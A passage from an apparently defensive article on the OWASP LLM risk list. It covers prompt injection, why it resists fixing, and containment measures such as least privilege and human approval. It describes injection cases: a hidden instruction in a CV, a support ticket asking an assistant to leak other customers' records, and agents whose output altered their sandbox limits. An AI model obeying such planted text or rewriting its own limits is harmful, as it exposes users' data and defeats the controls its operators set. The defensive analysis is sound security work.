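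Two of the researchers independently matched each advisory in the sample to one or more entries on the 2025 list. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently apply the entries fairly consistently, at least when they have a detailed guideline and can choose more than one entry.

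| 2025 entry | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Thirty-seven advisories had several labels. Seven of them combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, much like the email assistant. In one, an attacker's prompt influenced the input to a tool, and the software passed that input to a component that could run commands.

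The list may also have gaps. The counts in the table add up to 136, but the researchers assigned at least 144 labels, since 63 advisories had one, 30 had at least two and the seven just mentioned had at least three. The labels missing from the table were probably "miscellaneous", which the researchers used for advisories that fit none of the ten entries. If so, there were at least eight such advisories among the 100. Shifat and colleagues don't give a figure.

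The supply chain share is large partly because the researchers used GitHub's advisories, which cover packages that other people install. A flaw in one of these packages can easily become a supply chain problem for its users. A study of chatbots that companies had built for themselves would probably find fewer such cases.

The choice of source also helps explain why misinformation is missing here but near the top of OWASP's incident record. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, there is usually no faulty package version, so nobody writes an advisory. OWASP's record drew partly on a database of harms involving AI, which can include harms that involve no flaw in the code. Shifat and colleagues caution that the two empty categories may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk.

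The mix of sources can change a ranking even when the risks themselves stay the same. Suppose half the reports in a harm database concern misinformation and no vulnerability reports do. A record with 90 vulnerability reports and 10 harm reports would then contain 5 percent misinformation. With 50 of each, the figure would be 25 percent. ReversingLabs doesn't say how many of OWASP's incidents came from each kind of source, so it is hard to know how much the mix contributed to misinformation's high place in the record.

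Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of code flaw peculiar to LLM software. The most common flaws in the full set of 295 were familiar ones, such as code injection (24 cases) and command injection (22), in which an attacker gets a program to run code or commands of the attacker's choosing. However, the researchers counted CWE labels, which catalogue known flaws, so their method was poorly suited to finding new ones. The finding still supports Haller's argument that ordinary computing infrastructure is often easier to attack than the model, and that the 2023 list hardly covered it. Six of the advisories labeled supply chain involved an ordinary flaw, a critical function that users could use without logging in.

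Shifat and colleagues recommend using the list together with CWE, since CWE identifies the flaw in the code and the list describes how a model exposes it. GitHub's advisories have a field for the CWE label but none for the list's categories, so the researchers had to review 133 packages by hand to find out which ones involved LLMs. One advisory described a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for building language models into text-processing software, that let attackers run their own code through a prompt template. The CWE label, code injection, is correct and would lead a programmer to the faulty function, but a company using the package couldn't learn from it that the attack came through prompts.

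## Prompt injection as an unsolved problem at the top of the list

Prompt injection has come first in all three editions of the list, and nobody has found a complete fix for it. OWASP now tells developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, which is good advice. Whether prompt injection belongs in first place is still open to question, because the incident record supports that ranking much less than the community vote does.

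### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box into a SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change what the command does, and may obtain the shop's customer records.

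Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as something to search for, whatever it contains. A developer who does this everywhere has eliminated the vulnerability.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. Jason Soroko of the security company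 Sectigo told ReversingLabs that models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, so every mitigation lowers the odds of a successful attack but does not eliminate them.

David C describes three such mitigations: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and marking outside content as data. Marking makes attacks harder, but the model still has to treat the marked content as data. Blocking known phrases is weaker because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

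Defenses that lower the odds of a successful prompt injection are useful, but attackers can overcome them by trying repeatedly. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent for 100 attempts. A defense that stops 99.9 percent cuts this to about 10 percent, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

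### From expecting a fix to calling the problem unavoidable

Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that most people in the field now consider prompt injection inevitable. When the list first came out, he thought developers could largely avoid it if they took enough care, as with SQL injection, but he said this proved false. Model developers keep making their models more resistant, he said, but attackers are improving faster. ReversingLabs reports no figures for this, so it is best taken as the impression of someone who has followed the problem for three years.

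The change of mind about whether prompt injection can be fixed seems to predate the 2026 list. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition, from 2025, still reflected some hope of a model that would resist being fooled. But SC Media, in a series it produced with OWASP about that edition, had already written that nobody was going to "patch" their way out of the problem.

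David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, is a little more cautious than Wilson and thinks it "very possible" that developers will never be able to mitigate prompt injection completely. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covered an earlier NCSC warning, and its headline makes the comparison that David C now calls dangerous. He objects to using the comparison as a guide to fixing prompt injection, but he thinks the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk.

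Others leave more room for an eventual solution. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at Pillar Security. Fogel blames the architecture of current models and discusses what defenders should do until models, and the software that runs them, can enforce firm boundaries. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* lists separating instructions from data among the promising lines of research. Even perfect separation would leave some hard cases, though. If a user asks an assistant to work through a shared to-do list, the assistant has to take instructions from a document that other people can edit.

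### An item nobody can tick off

A checklist item suggests a task that a team can complete, such as adopting parameterized queries. Prompt injection doesn't fit that format well, because a team can install a filter, mark LLM01:2026 as done and still have an application that sometimes follows instructions from an untrusted source.

Product tables encourage this mistake. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, marks prompt injection as "Detect + Prevent" in its own table for the 2026 list. The accompanying text, by a co-leader of that edition, explains that Zenity can block actions only on some platforms, and only if customers switch blocking on. A buyer who copies just the table into a spreadsheet leaves out both conditions. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

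A checklist can still help if it includes a question that a team can answer. Citadelo, another security company, begins its checklist by telling teams to assume that prompt injection will succeed. They then find every place where untrusted content reaches the model and determine the worst possible outcome. A team can finish that exercise, though it has to repeat it whenever somebody connects a new tool. David C adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

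### Containment in practice

Because prompt injection has no fix, OWASP recommends containment, which means limiting what a manipulated model can reach or do. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Wilson's recommendations: read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

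Suppose a software company's support staff use an AI assistant to read customers' tickets, look up accounts and send replies. An attacker files a ticket with a hidden instruction to include other customers' records in the reply. If the assistant has a general database connection, it might copy the whole customer table. A read-only tool that opens one account at a time would prevent it from deleting anything or copying the whole table at once, but it could still open another customer's account.

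Running the assistant under the staff member's identity stops it from seeing anything that person can't see, but this doesn't help much if support staff can open every account. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes the 2026 list's passage on this kind of attack. An outsider plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and the model uses the employee's higher privileges to do what the outsider couldn't.

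David C mentions a stricter rule from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading the attacker's ticket, the assistant could then open only the attacker's account. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this by comparing the account the assistant requests with the account on the ticket. The ticket's wording can't affect this check because the code doesn't interpret the text.

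A person would have to approve the remaining risky actions, such as issuing a refund or closing an account. The attacker might still get the assistant to write a misleading summary, and a staff member might believe it.

Researchers are also working on mitigating prompt injection through design. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on this approach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues followed it with a paper on which architectures suit which situations.

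In SecureW2's *‘Be Water’* (2026), Wilson says that a coding agent should have its own credentials and not borrow the developer's. This is compatible with his other advice on identity if the agent has a separate account whose permissions never exceed the developer's. The company can then see whether the agent or the developer did something, and can give the agent less access than the developer has.

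Containment can also fail. Fogel described attacks in which an allow-list, the list of commands an agent may run, already contained the commands the attack needed. In other cases, an agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A limit is therefore useful only if the agent can't rewrite it and the permitted actions are fairly harmless.

Willison warns against the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in any session without human approval. The support assistant has all three, so the company could comply by having an employee approve each reply. Fogel thinks both ideas help reduce damage, but says researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. He also wants monitoring that keeps pace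 with agents, automatic ways to stop them, and credentials that expire quickly.

### Does prompt injection deserve first place?

Prompt injection ranked first in the community vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it argues that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks end up in public databases, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. Invicti repeats this explanation as fact, describing the low count as a measure of defensive spending.

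The explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it, because a lack of attacks would also produce one. It also fits poorly with other remarks from people in the project. Wilson believes attackers are improving faster than the models, and Fogel says most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. If both are right, attackers have many poorly defended systems to choose from, and strong defenses at mature companies don't explain why those systems produce so few recorded incidents.

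Another explanation is that the classifiers filed many of these incidents by result rather than cause. Zenity's article calls prompt injection, along with two other risks, "inert text until something downstream trusts it", so people may notice only the harm that follows. The article mentions EchoLeak, a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim and could easily count as sensitive information disclosure.

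The GitHub study by Shifat and colleagues gives this explanation some support, because prompt injection ranked third when they allowed several labels per advisory. But they used different sources from OWASP, so the multiple labels may not fully explain the higher rank.

Victims may also fail to notice attacks. If an assistant quietly sends a file to the wrong place, its owner has little to report unless someone reads the logs. Alternatively, attackers may not have needed prompt injection much so far because ordinary flaws are easier to exploit. In that case the vote is partly a forecast. SQL injection attacks peaked more than a decade after they were first described, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously.

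The vote for prompt injection may be too high. Mend.io attributes the low vote for misinformation to a focus on attackers, and the same focus could lead practitioners to overrate prompt injection.

More incident reports of the same kind wouldn't separate these explanations. The table suggests data that would.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Strong defenses prevent incidents | Logs with many blocked attempts, and more successful attacks per application at companies with weaker defenses |
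| Classifiers file incidents under the result | A much higher count when reviewers relabel a sample of OWASP's 6,639 incidents and allow several labels each |
| Victims don't notice | Tests in which companies miss most of the harmless instructions that testers plant in their systems |
| Attackers rarely try it yet | Few attempts even against undefended decoy systems |
| Practitioners overrate it | Few attempts, few missed attacks and low losses per incident, across companies with strong and weak defenses |

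Relabeling would be the easiest first step, because OWASP already has the reports. Recording losses would also help, since counting incidents gives a trivial one the same weight as a ruinous one.

For now, prompt injection ranks first mostly on practitioners' judgment. That judgment is defensible because prompt injection has no complete fix and can trigger several of the other risks. The exact rank matters less to developers than the debate suggests, because narrow tools and tight permissions are also the remedy for excessive agency, whose rank in the vote is consistent with the incident record.

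### Maccherone and Hayes on control

Larry Maccherone, who doubts that reducing an agent's agency makes it safer, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but worries about what companies will do with it. He expects that most security professionals, if told to contain the damage, will add another gate, approval step or policy engine. He argues that this won't work because an agent produces its behavior afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather have systems that detect a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt to prevent it from happening again.

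Hayes thinks OWASP's advice is sound because it moves the problem to a layer that security teams can control. Nobody can guarantee that prompt injection will fail, but a model's permissions can be deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer. He would give an agent credentials that grant access only to what it needs, expire quickly and are easy to revoke. A successful injection against an agent that can reach only one record then leaves the company with a log entry instead of a possible breach. Hayes's employer sells access-management products, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is still sound.

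Maccherone's argument is strong against approval steps. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, the reviewer has to spend more than an hour a day on them and will probably start approving them without reading. The argument is much weaker against permissions, which don't require anyone to predict what an agent will do. A credential that opens only one customer's account won't open another, whatever the agent plans. Feedback also comes too late for some failures, since a company can't take back private records once an attacker has them.

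Hayes's approach is harder to apply when nobody knows beforehand what access a task will need. An agent that repairs faults in a live system may have to change a component no one expected to be involved. Narrow permissions could stop it from making the repair, but permissions broad enough for any repair would let a fooled agent do a lot of damage.

Wilson describes a compromise in his interview with SecureW2. Exabeam has shipped agents with tightly limited tasks for 18 months. It starts with uses it thinks it can protect, monitors them, fixes weaknesses and then gradually allows more. Exabeam is therefore using the kind of feedback Maccherone wants when it decides whether to loosen the limits Hayes wants.
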